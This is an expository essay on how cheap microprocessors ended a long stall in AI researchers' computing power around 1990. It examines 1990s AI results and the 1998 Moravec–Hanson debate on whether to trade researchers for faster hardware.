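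They credit the increase in the mid-1980s to a new style of processor design, the reduced instruction set computer (RISC). RISC processors use simple instructions, which makes it easier to start one before the previous one has finished. Designers also added caches, small, fast memories that hold recently used data so the processor doesn't wait for main memory. By 2001 the best microprocessors were about 15 times as fast as better manufacturing alone would have made them.

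Changes in software made these designs easier to sell. Programmers had mostly stopped writing in assembly language, which is specific to one processor, and the Unix operating system ran on machines from many manufacturers. A company could therefore introduce a new processor that did not run old programs unchanged, a freedom the PDP-10 laboratories had lacked.

Gwennap measured similar growth, with the fastest RISC chips improving by 55% a year from 1986 to 1995. Intel's PC chips improved by 40% a year up to the 486 and 50% a year after it, even though they kept an older style of instruction set. He attributed about 40% a year to better manufacturing. Measured in doublings, manufacturing accounts for roughly three quarters of RISC growth on his figures and two thirds on Hennessy and Patterson's.

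At the old rate of 35% a year, the freeze would still have ended, but the gains would have been much smaller. The 1991 Dell had a speed of 11.1, which eight years of 35% growth would have raised to about 120 by 1999. The 1999 Dell actually reached 1,182.

That is also well above the roughly 430 that growth of 58% a year would have produced. One reason is that $3,000 bought a machine closer to the newest technology. The 1991 Dell used a chip that Intel introduced in 1989, while the 1995 model used a chip introduced that year. *Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, an earlier study by Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport (1993), found that quality-adjusted PC prices fell particularly sharply in 1992.

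Another post on The Shape of Code combines five versions of a standard benchmark and gives a much lower estimate of average growth. It finds that desktop speeds rose about 26% a year in the 1990s, or tenfold in a decade, while McCallum's Dells became 150 times as fast between 1991 and 2001. An average includes slow models as well as new ones, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The method of joining the benchmarks may also contribute, because a small error at each change of version carries over to all later years.

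Competition pushed manufacturers to keep up. In Gwennap's charts, MIPS, Hewlett-Packard and Sun overtake one another in the late 1980s, and DEC takes the lead in late 1992. At one point Sun fell as much as 60% behind the leader. Intel cut the price of its 386 chip by only 10% a year until AMD began selling a competing version, and then the price dropped quickly. According to Moravec, the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers shrank from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months. By then engineers were designing chips and computers on workstations instead of drafting boards, so faster computers helped them build the next ones.

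But none of this explains why a change came around 1990. Growth in processor speed picked up in the mid-1980s, and Gwennap's trend for RISC chips continues at the same rate through 1990. The change for AI around then was in which machines laboratories bought.

### The killer micros

In October 1989 Eugene Brooks, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in an online discussion group that the best microprocessors had overtaken supercomputers on scalar code. Scalar code handles one item at a time, while vector code applies the same arithmetic to a long list of numbers. Brooks reported that one mostly scalar program ran faster on a 40 MHz Intel chip than on a Cray X-MP, although the Cray had a much more mature compiler. He called the chips "killer micros" and predicted that they would take over vector code too.

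Others in the group accepted the first claim and disputed the second. John McCalpin (1989), in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, wrote from Florida State University that several of his programs ran more than 100 times as fast on an ETA-10G supercomputer as on a good microprocessor. They needed hundreds of hours on the supercomputer, which would have meant over a year on a workstation. A newer workstation with vector circuits narrowed the gap to a factor of 20. He then worked out when the supercomputer was still worth using:

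24 hours ÷ 20 = 1.2 hours

A workstation that runs all day does as much computing as the supercomputer does in 1.2 hours. A researcher who gets less than 1.2 hours a day on the supercomputer therefore gets results sooner from the workstation. George Seibel, of the University of California, San Francisco, made a similar point in the same discussion, asking how often anyone got a Cray processor to themselves.

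On Brooks's claim, a supercomputer no longer offered any advantage for most AI programs, even with no waiting, because LISP programs are mainly scalar. In 1990 a well-funded laboratory could still buy more speed than a workstation offered, but not much more. McCallum lists a $150,000 computer from MIPS Computer Systems that was about five times as fast as a SPARCstation 1 and cost 17 times as much.

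Microprocessors also removed the economic case for time-sharing, because large computers no longer gave more speed per dollar. In 1990 DEC's VAX 6000-410 minicomputer had a speed of 6.8 and cost $175,300. A year later, the Dell 433P was 1.6 times as fast for about a sixtieth of the price. A department that still pooled its money for one big VAX would have paid more for a slower processor, though it might have had other good reasons to buy one, such as larger disks and more reliable storage.

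Brooks was also largely right about future supercomputers, which he expected to contain hundreds or thousands of ordinary microprocessors. Intel's ASCI Red, which McCallum dates to 1996, had 9,632, and Hennessy and Patterson later wrote that even high-end supercomputers used collections of microprocessors. Brooks (1989) reports in *Evans and Sutherland quits the superbusiness* that the head of Cray Research had already called the chips' progress "astounding" at the Supercomputing '89 conference.

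### One machine per researcher

Dilution also had a natural limit. A laboratory can spread its hardware money over more, cheaper machines until everyone has their own. After that, buying more does little for most programs.

Suppose 16 people in a laboratory share a VAX-11/780 that cost $145,000 in 1985. In 1989 the same money buys 16 SPARCstations, so each person has a machine ten times as fast as the VAX and no longer has to wait for the others. By 1995 it buys more than 50 Dell PCs, or three each. Some work, such as long runs of learning programs, can use the extra machines. But a person writing and testing an ordinary program would rather have one faster computer, and the laboratory can afford it.

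The number of active programs per machine had fallen from perhaps ten to one, and it could fall no further. If spending per person then stays the same, as it roughly seems to have done in computer science, spending per machine also stays the same, and all further gains in price-performance go into making machines faster.

This explains the price floor better than Moravec's remark that nobody needed a cheaper computer. Researchers would have been happy to pay less for the same machine. They stopped moving to cheaper classes of machine because they had no more colleagues to equip and could spend the money they saved on speed instead. The freeze therefore probably ended at different times in different places. A rich laboratory that gave everyone a workstation in 1987 reached the limit of one machine per researcher several years before a department that was still sharing a VAX in 1991.

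Machine prices could stay level only while the number of researchers grew no faster than funding. If the field had doubled in size every few years on a fixed budget, each researcher's share would have kept shrinking, and some of the hardware gains would again have gone into making machines cheaper instead of faster.

### A market built for other buyers

AI funding had almost no influence on these changes. It affected how soon a laboratory could give everyone a computer, but even there the main cause was cheaper computers. DARPA funded early university research on RISC processors, but as part of its work on chip design. Manufacturers then developed the processors for engineers, offices and households.

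Hennessy and Patterson estimate that manufacturers sold 150 million desktop microprocessors in 2000. If 10,000 AI researchers had each bought a new computer that year, they would have accounted for one sale in 15,000. Eric Raymond, a programmer who joined the killer-micro discussion, summed up the economics as "speed goes where the volume market is". Chipmakers could spread the cost of a new design over so many customers that they could afford improvements that had seemed impossible. He gave Lisp machines as an example of what happened to computers without such a market.

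AI therefore no longer needed a sponsor to pay for faster hardware. In 1992 Moravec got only 40 MIPS from the DARPA-funded Connection Machine. A year later, a PC that McCallum rates at 62 MIPS sold for $2,999. Even if AI budgets had stopped growing in 1990, the machines on researchers' desks would have become about 100 times as fast by the end of the decade.

In return, AI researchers had to accept hardware designed for other customers. McCalpin pointed out that vector programs need to move far more data between memory and processor than ordinary programs do, about 24 bytes per clock cycle for each vector unit. Chipmakers have a strong financial reason to leave out capacity that most buyers won't use, and the same applied to any special feature that AI might have needed. LISP programs could do without special features. Programs that did large amounts of regular arithmetic, such as neural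 networks and the early stages of vision, also gained from faster PCs, but researchers would have to wait for chips suited to them until buyers in some other mass market wanted the same kind.

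## What AI programs did with more power in the 1990s

By the mid-1990s AI researchers had machines 10 to 100 times as fast as those of ten years earlier, and they made progress on several old problems. Programs read handwriting, transcribed speech, steered a van across the United States, played backgammon nearly as well as the best humans, and proved a conjecture from the 1930s. Moravec credited the faster machines, writing that "seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting". But most of these programs also used methods or data that nobody had in 1975, so faster hardware explains some of the results better than others.

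### A ladder for robot vision

Moravec's most specific claim concerns vision. He listed what a program could do with live images at each level of speed:

| Speed | What the program can do | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | The Stanford Cart's early line-following |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complicated gray patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
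| 100 MIPS | Follow roads and other moderately unpredictable features | Long trips by Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings | Several stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Demonstrations that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The last row is an extrapolation. A 10-MIPS computer executes 36 billion instructions in an hour, and a 10,000-MIPS computer could do the same work in 3.6 seconds. The fourth row is consistent with the Stanford Cart, which needed about a billion instructions to travel a meter. At 1,000 MIPS, those would have taken about a second.

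The ladder also depends on how efficient the programs were when Moravec drew it. His own three-dimensional maps are in the fourth row only because he made the mapping program 100 times as efficient in 1992. With the method he started with, they would have needed about 100,000 MIPS.

In July 1995, on the best-known Navlab trip, a van steered itself for about 98% of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego while its passengers worked the accelerator and brakes. Its steering program, RALPH, was largely hand-designed, unlike ALVINN, the trained neural network that had steered an earlier Navlab.

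More speed did not make robots reliable enough to sell. According to Moravec, robots that planned their own routes appeared in laboratories in the mid-1990s, as microprocessors reached 100 MIPS. The best could navigate office hallways for days before getting confused, but customers wanted at least six months. Some industrial robots did run for years without a fault, on routes that experts had programmed and then corrected after each failure. The faster research robots could handle unfamiliar buildings, but they had not been through years of such corrections.

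### Reading digits and letters

Moravec also noticed that people wrote programs differently as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from carefully handwritten code. At around 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with a wide range of hypotheses. Such programs had so many adjustable numbers that a learning procedure set them better than an overworked programmer could.

His example was software that reads printed text. Good programs appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS. They used hand-built detectors to look for parts of letters, and they learned very little. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn an unusual typeface from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from examples. Handwriting readers for sorting mail followed a similar path.

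Research on handwritten digits shows that learning could replace hand design on much slower computers. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained a neural network on 7,291 digits from American mail. Training took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, and the network misread 5% of 2,007 digits that were not used in training. The group had chosen the first layers of connections by hand in an earlier system, but in this one back-propagation set all the connections.

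Soon afterwards, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues in the same group described a larger version in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. The network receives an image of 16 by 16 points. Four detectors, each covering a patch of 5 by 5 points at a time, scan the whole image, and each produces a map of where its feature appears. The network averages neighboring points in each map, so that a slightly shifted stroke makes little difference, and then repeats the scanning and averaging with 12 more detectors. Ten output units, one for each digit, combine the results. Because each detector uses the same numbers everywhere in the image, the network has 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent numbers to learn.

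This design contained a good deal of human knowledge about shapes, even though the detectors came from training. The group trained the network on handwritten and printed digits together, and it misread 3.4% of 2,707 test images. All of the roughly 92 errors were on the 2,007 handwritten digits, so the error rate for handwriting was about 4.6%. A faster computer would not have fixed most of these errors, because about half came from an earlier program that had separated the digits badly and another quarter from wrong labels in the data.

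Training again took about three days, this time on a SPARCstation 1, which was about ten times as fast as a VAX-11/780. The same software would therefore have needed about a month on a VAX. A count of the arithmetic gives a similar answer. Back-propagation takes about six operations per connection for each image, and the network saw 9,840 images 30 times:

98,442 connections × 6 operations × 295,200 presentations = about 170 billion operations

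A VAX reached 140,000 operations a second on linear equations, and at that speed this comes to two weeks. Both figures are well below the four months implied by the published training-compute estimate for the group's first network. That estimate is probably too high.

A patient researcher could therefore have trained this network in 1980, but designing it would have been much harder. The group arrived at the design by cutting down an earlier network with four times as many independent parameters. They could complete about 120 three-day training runs in a year on a SPARCstation, compared with about 12 runs on a VAX if they had it to themselves.

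Using the trained network took far less computing than training it. The group put it on a signal-processing chip in an ordinary PC, where it classified more than 30 prepared digits a second. Moravec saw this as a general advantage for machines, because a manufacturer could train a program on a large computer and copy the result into thousands of small ones, whereas every animal has to learn for itself.

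### Speech and the cost of learning from data

Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II speech recognizer, demonstrated in 1992, had a vocabulary of several thousand words and could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker. It used hidden Markov models, which treat a word as a series of hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing different sounds. According to Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon group estimated these probabilities from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers.

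The workstation and its signal-processing circuits together provided about 115 MIPS. Harpy, the group's 1976 program, used about 30 million instructions for each second of speech. If Sphinx II roughly kept up with the speaker, it used at most four times as many, a small increase for a program that had a vocabulary several times as large and handled speakers it had not been trained on. Most of the improvement must have come from the statistical method and the recordings.

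The statistical method dated from the 1970s. James Baker's program at IBM took about an hour for each sentence, so a computer 100 times as fast would still have taken 36 seconds. Researchers also had to reduce the amount of searching, using methods like Harpy's.

Learning from recordings also takes computing power. If training on a second of speech takes as many instructions as recognizing it, a 1-MIPS computer would need over two and a half years for one pass through 200 hours of speech. Speech groups had little reason to collect that much data during the freeze.

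### A backgammon program that taught itself

Backgammon was hard for the methods that had worked in chess. A player can roll 21 different combinations of dice and has about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one turn ahead means considering about 400 possibilities. Even a supercomputer could not search far, so a program had to evaluate positions well instead.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM first trained a neural network called Neurogammon on games by human experts, and it won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes the learning rule. The network estimates the chance of winning after every move. If the estimate rises from one move to the next, the earlier one was probably too low, so the program adjusts the network to raise it. It also corrects still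 earlier estimates, by smaller amounts. At the end of the game, the program uses the actual result in place of the next estimate.

Nobody knew whether this would work. Mathematicians had proved that the rule leads to correct predictions, but only for much simpler networks, and Tesauro listed several reasons it might fail. The network started with random settings and was given only the rules of the game, so its first games could last thousands of moves. Yet it learned to play at a strong intermediate level, better than comparable networks trained on expert games.

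Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that play kept improving as the network and the number of games grew. The best network without any expert knowledge had 40 internal units and had played 200,000 games. It was about as good as Neurogammon. When Tesauro added the descriptions of positions that he had designed for Neurogammon, the program became much stronger:

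| Version | Training games | Result against leading players | Average loss per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Lost 13 points in 51 games | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | Lost 7 points in 38 games | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Lost 1 point in 40 games | 0.03 |

The trend is encouraging, but dice make results over 40 games unreliable. Version 2.0 also began to look ahead during play. Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played against the program, judged the last version extremely close to the best human players. He also thought it had found some new strategies that improved on how top players usually played.

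TD-Gammon ran on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, according to Tech Monitor. The cost of training the 40-unit network gives an idea of what slower machines would have meant. It had about 200 inputs and therefore about 8,000 connections, each needing a multiplication and an addition. A normal game lasts about 55 moves, and the program evaluates about 20 positions before each:

200,000 games × 55 moves × 20 positions × 16,000 operations = 3.5 trillion operations

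A VAX would have needed nearly ten months. This estimate is low because it leaves out the adjustments to the network and the very long early games.

Besides computing power, TD-Gammon needed back-propagation and a learning rule that Richard Sutton published only in 1988, although Samuel's checkers program had used a related idea in the 1950s. Researchers who applied the method to chess and Go in the following years had no comparable success, so TD-Gammon worked partly because the method suited backgammon.

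Hans Berliner, an expert programmer, also came surprisingly close to TD-Gammon 1.0's level of play with BKG, a backgammon program he carefully developed in the 1970s on the computers of the freeze. BKG won a short match against the world champion in 1979. Robertie estimated that it would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against world-class players, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 for TD-Gammon 1.0.

### The Robbins conjecture

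Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to derive all of it. Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms joined by "or" don't matter. Herbert Robbins soon proposed a simpler replacement for the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Here n means "not" and + means "or". Neither Robbins nor Huntington could prove that the new equation was enough, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students also worked on the problem.

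On October 10, 1996, William McCune's program EQP found a proof at Argonne National Laboratory. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, reports that the successful search took about eight days on an RS/6000 processor, not the five weeks that Moravec gave, and used about 30 megabytes of memory. Moravec may have counted other searches as well. If the processor ran at Moravec's figure of 50 MIPS:

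8 days × 86,400 seconds × 50 million instructions = about 35 trillion instructions

A 1-MIPS computer would have taken 400 days to run the search. A VAX with eight megabytes of memory could not have held it, so the shortage of memory would have been at least as serious as the lack of speed.

EQP built on work by Steve Winker, who had proved in the early 1980s that the conjecture would follow from either of two simpler conditions. One is that there are two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP proved that this condition holds, and the conjecture then followed from Winker's result. The program also had the rules about order and grouping built in, so it saved time by treating x + y and y + x as the same expression.

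The search also depended on trial and error. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, quotes McCune's description of making many runs, studying the output and adjusting the settings before trying again. The faster machine helped most with this process, because a researcher can learn from failed searches that take a week, but hardly anyone would plan a project around ones that take a year.

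The proof is particularly good evidence for Moravec because it came from automated reasoning. Hanson had objected that Moravec's examples all came from fields known for needing computing power, and he saw no reason to expect progress to follow hardware in fields that needed knowledge more. His objection holds for large collections of common-sense facts, but theorem proving belongs to the side of AI whose researchers, by Moravec's account, most doubted that they needed faster machines.

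### Faster machines, better methods and more data

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested what had limited the 1989 digit reader. He rebuilt the smaller network and trained it on a laptop, which took 90 seconds instead of three days. The original images seem to have been lost, so he shrank digits from a newer collection to the same size. He then added later inventions one after another, and separately tried a larger set of training images. The last column gives times for the 1989 workstation, scaled from the original three days.

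| Version | Errors on 2,007 test digits | Training time in 1989 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 102 | 3 days |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 | 3 days |
| With a newer way of measuring errors | 87 | 3 days |
| And a newer training rule (AdamW) | 72 | 3 days |
| And slightly shifted images | 43 | 8 days |
| And dropout, with simpler units | 32 | 12 days |
| Original method with 50,000 images | 54 | 3 months |
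| New methods with 50,000 images | 24 | – |

Dropout randomly switches off some units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Together, the new methods removed about 60% of the errors and took four times as much computing. Using seven times as many images removed only a third of the errors and took about 30 times as much computing.

The same method with the same data gives the same network, so the laptop's speed alone did not improve the results. On this small problem, LeCun's group could have gained more from the ideas of the next 30 years than from a faster workstation. The speed did let Karpathy try each change within minutes. He also concluded that any further large improvement would need a bigger network, which in 1989 would have required a bigger computer.

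The digit experiments also depended on shared data. The US Postal Service supplied the images, and its contractors had already found the zip codes and separated the digits. The group had used mostly the same images a year earlier, so it could compare its fully trained network with its earlier, partly handmade one on nearly the same test. Later researchers had larger public collections, including the one Karpathy used.

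Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared the contributions of hardware and algorithms across a wider range of problems, including chess, Go, factoring large numbers, logic puzzles and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. If this is measured in doublings, then in a decade when computers became 100 times as fast, algorithms would have become 10 to 100 times as efficient. Improvements mostly came in small steps. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate, but with low confidence.

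*How quickly do algorithms improve?*, a later MIT survey, found that the rate of improvement varied widely between problems. When the problems were large, 43% of algorithm families improved at least as fast as hardware did under Moore's Law. The researchers measured worst-case running times, which can differ greatly from running times on ordinary problems.

Neither study can completely separate the effects of faster computers and better algorithms, because programmers use faster computers to find better algorithms, and some algorithms become worth using only when computers are fast enough.

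### How a slow machine can hide a good method

TD-Gammon shows how the second effect could have worked during the freeze. If somebody had invented the whole method in 1980 and run it on a VAX for a week, the network would have completed fewer than 5,000 games, by the estimate above. Tesauro found that networks learned elementary tactics in their first few thousand games and more sophisticated ideas only after several tens of thousands. The inventor would have seen a program clearly worse than BKG and might reasonably have given up.

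A comparison on slow machines favors methods that do well with little computing. A method that improves faster than another as computing grows can lose at 1 MIPS and win easily at 100. When machines stay at the same speed for a decade, researchers see only the first result.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an effect of this kind in modern language models. It compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The researchers trained small versions of both, with about 1.6 million to 29 million adjustable numbers, and measured how much less computing the Transformer needed to predict text equally well.

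To reach a low standard of prediction, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM. To reach a higher standard, which required more computing for both designs, it needed 29 times less. Extending the trend to the amounts of computing common in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. The advantage from most other improvements did not grow with scale. Changes to details of the Transformer each saved less than half of the computing, and the saving was about the same at every scale tested.

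Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to about 10^22 operations, the level that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023:

| Improvement | Reduction in computing needed |
| --- | --- |
| Changing from the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Choosing a better balance between network size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
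| All together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, counted in doublings. For a small project using 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold hardware improvement from a decade of Moore's Law. The researchers point out that such methods are hard to recognize early. Some might do worse than existing methods in small experiments.

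The 2023 figures are far beyond the range the team tested, and a small error in the measured trend would change them a lot. The LSTM may also have done worse than it could have, since few people have studied how best to enlarge one. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows is firmer, because the growth appears within the range of the experiments.

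A Transformer would have been useless for language during the freeze. Its 7.9-fold advantage applies at about 10^15 operations, which would have taken a VAX more than 220 years and a SPARCstation 1 more than 20 years, so nobody working on those machines could have found out that the design was better. But Karpathy's improved digit reader, which works on small images, would have trained in 12 days on the workstation of 1989, or in about four months on a VAX.

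There is less historical evidence that slow machines kept researchers from recognizing good methods. The clearest case is statistical speech recognition, which later became the standard approach although its early programs were too slow for everyday experiments. In chess, the Northwestern team discovered the value of examining every move only after it had spent years on a more selective program. Researchers seldom publish abandoned experiments, so nobody can say how many other methods of the 1970s would have worked on a faster computer.

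## The 1998 exchange on fewer researchers with larger machines

If slow machines held AI back, funders could have bought faster ones by paying fewer people. Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point to Moravec in March 1998, in the commentary published with Moravec's paper. Over the next ten days, the two began to develop this simple dilemma into an economic model.

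### Median or maximum

Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine the rate of AI progress. If it was the median researcher's, funders could have sped up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it was the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show how fast that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990.

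Moravec replied that only a few exceptional fields had supercomputers. Only a handful existed, and most were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The CDC and Cray machines that played chess were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. AI laboratories did have a few Connection Machines but hardly used them.

Even so, a chart of the maximum computing power used for AI would not be flat. The best chess program had 18 MIPS in 1978, and the largest Butterfly of 1985 had about 64 MIPS on paper. The claim of a freeze is therefore about typical machines, so Moravec still faces the first half of the dilemma.

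His answer to that half was mostly political. Taking the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the remaining 1% would have made individual computers 100 times as powerful, "about a seven year advantage". But he thought the political reaction would probably have cut funding by 90%.

The seven-year figure is correct for the 1990s, because a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings and computing power was doubling about every year. Price-performance improved more slowly during the freeze, according to Moravec's figures, so a hundredfold lead equaled about 13 years of progress in the 1970s and 10 in the 1980s.

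Hanson pointed out that Moravec's conclusion would hold even if the field had lost 90% of its funding. A tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers still gives each of them ten times as much. By Moravec's logic, progress would still have been faster, so Hanson asked whether Moravec would have supported such a cut at the time and whether he supported one in 1998.

Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got 100 trillion operations a second overnight. But he still thought computing power set the pace of AI progress under the conditions of 1998. He expected commercial competition to find the best trade-off between "faster typewriters and more monkeys".

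The monkeys stood for trial and error. Moravec estimated that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, and he thought engineers could produce it with a feasible number of experiments. Hanson had also asked whether faster hardware would speed up collecting the terabytes of knowledge that Moravec said intelligence requires. Moravec didn't answer directly, but he agreed that larger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than the field had managed so far.

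### Four scenarios

On March 28 Moravec put his intuition into a simple model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a baseline computer with full support. The baseline computer has 100 MIPS in the first year, and full human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Doubling the spending doubles the computing power, and the cost of computing halves every year.

Going from 100 MIPS to 100 million MIPS is a factor of a million, or almost exactly 20 doublings. With 1,000 researchers on baseline computers, Moravec therefore expected full AI in year 20. In the other three scenarios, he dismissed some of the researchers and gave the rest larger computers.

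He apparently lost track of the salaries. He described the second scenario as firing half the researchers and using the money to double everyone else's computing power. But 500 researchers cost $50 million and their doubled computers cost $100 million, which leaves $50 million of the original $200 million unspent. In all four scenarios, he spent $100 million a year on computers and saved the salaries of the people he had dismissed. If he had spent those on computers too, the last scenario would have given each researcher:

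($200 million − 10 × $100,000) ÷ 10 = $19.9 million, or 199 times the baseline

The last two columns below make the same correction for each scenario.

| Researchers | Computing per researcher | Full AI in year | Yearly spending | Computing per researcher at $200 million a year | Years needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Baseline | 20 | $200 million | Baseline | 19.9 |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 | $150 million | 3 times | 18.3 |
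| 125 | 8 times | 17 | $112.5 million | 15 times | 16.0 |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 | $101 million | 199 times | 12.3 |

The correction brings full AI forward by at most about a year. Salaries were half of the original budget, so spending all of that money on hardware would only double the computing power, and one doubling saves one year.

The starting speed matters much more. In Moravec's model, a $10 million-a-year supercomputer runs at 10,000 MIPS in the first year. But according to his paper, the most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and reached a few million MIPS. A machine that starts at 3 million MIPS needs about five doublings to reach the target, so the last scenario would take about five years instead of 14. This assumes that an AI program could use thousands of processors at once, which Moravec's own program had failed to do on the Connection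 Machine.

Moravec didn't recommend the last scenario. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in so short a time, since the last scenario provides only 140 researcher-years, compared with 20,000 in the first. He attributed the progress of information technology to hundreds of thousands of workers. Many of their contributions depended on luck, he argued, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Supercomputers also lacked the software and reliability of ordinary machines. Even if the ten succeeded, few applications would be worth $10 million a year, so most people would have to wait several more years for an affordable version.

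The ten researchers would also have less computing power in total. Each has a faster machine, but in any given year $100 million buys the same number of instructions however the laboratory divides it. That number doubles every year, so a project that ends in year 14 gets about 1/64 as much computing as one that ends in year 20. If AI requires many small experiments, concentrating the money makes the shortage worse.

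### A production function for research

Hanson called this the start of a model. To complete it, Moravec would have to say how many trials AI needed, what each one cost and how the number of trials varied with the number of researchers. A production function, the formula economists use to relate output to inputs, would be better still. It would give the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and computing power. With an expected rate of hardware improvement, one could then calculate the best research plan.

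A common choice is the Cobb–Douglas function:

output = A × computing^a × researchers^(1 − a)

A is a constant, and the exponent a is the weight of computing. With a weight of 0.2, 1% more computing raises output by about 0.2%. The table applies the function to Moravec's scenarios at equal spending, where computing is the total across all machines.

| Researchers | Output if a = 0.2 | Output if a = 0.5 | Output if a = 0.8 |
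| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 62% | 87% | 120% |
| 125 | 21% | 48% | 109% |
| 10 | 3% | 14% | 69% |

Dismissing half the researchers speeds up research only if computing has a large weight, and dismissing all but ten slows it down in every column. With this function, the best share of the budget to spend on computing equals computing's weight, a, so Moravec's equal split is ideal if a is 0.5.

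But the function assumes that enough researchers can make up for slow machines. In Moravec's model, by contrast, nobody can build full AI until a single computer reaches 100 million MIPS. This threshold makes his scenarios look attractive, but his only evidence for it was his estimate of the brain's computing power.

Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Waiting would save money because the funds could earn interest in the meantime. Moravec's first scenario uses 20,000 researcher-years at $200,000 each, including computers, for a total of $4 billion. Hiring 20,000 people for a single year at the end would also cost $4 billion, but at the 10% return Moravec assumed, a funder would have to set aside about $600 million at the start, compared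 with $1.7 billion to pay for research in all twenty years.

In practice, 20,000 new researchers could not do twenty years of work in one. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives two reasons. First, a second factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team may repeat the first team's work, and a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. Second, some steps have to happen in order. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise the number of people who can usefully work at once, but hardly anyone has studied how quickly that limit rises.

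Research also gets harder over time, even without crowding. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

### When waiting for a faster computer pays

The year after this exchange, five researchers at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory worked out when to delay a single large computation. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take N months on today's computer and the researcher waits s months before buying one, the job is finished after:

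s + N ÷ 2^(s/18) months

Waiting one month makes the new computer just under 4% faster. That saves more than a month only if the job would take longer than 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26, months on today's computer. A researcher should start any shorter job immediately. For a longer job of N months, the best wait is 26 × ln(N ÷ 26) months, after which the computation takes 26 months. For example, a researcher with a job of 41.2 months should wait a year, then buy a computer and run the job for 26 months. The job finishes more than three months earlier than if it had started immediately.

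The threshold falls to 17 months if computing power doubles yearly, as Moravec assumed, and rises to 35 months if it doubles every two years. *Simulations* (2012), a physics text, repeats the calculation with the 18-month doubling time but warns that Moore's Law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

Few AI computations of the freeze were long enough that waiting for a faster computer would have produced the result sooner. Based on the published estimate of its training compute, TD-Gammon would have taken about four years on a VAX. With computing power doubling every 18 months, the best plan would have been to wait 16 months before starting, which would have produced the result about six months earlier. The Robbins search, which took eight days, would have taken about 400 days at 1 MIPS, so waiting would only have delayed it.

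The formula also assumes that the researcher spends the same amount on the later computer. Many AI laboratories between 1975 and 1985 instead bought cheaper computers of about the same speed, so waiting would not have shortened their computations. And the formula assumes that the program is already finished, whereas AI researchers were still looking for the right one, and waiting would have kept them from learning from failed runs.

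### Estimates from modern AI laboratories

Economists have recently tried to estimate the kind of production function that Hanson asked for, to learn whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more computers. If researchers can substitute for computing, many automated researchers could make up for a shortage of computers. If not, they would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate for AI research, and Forethought and Epoch AI both used evidence from manufacturing instead.

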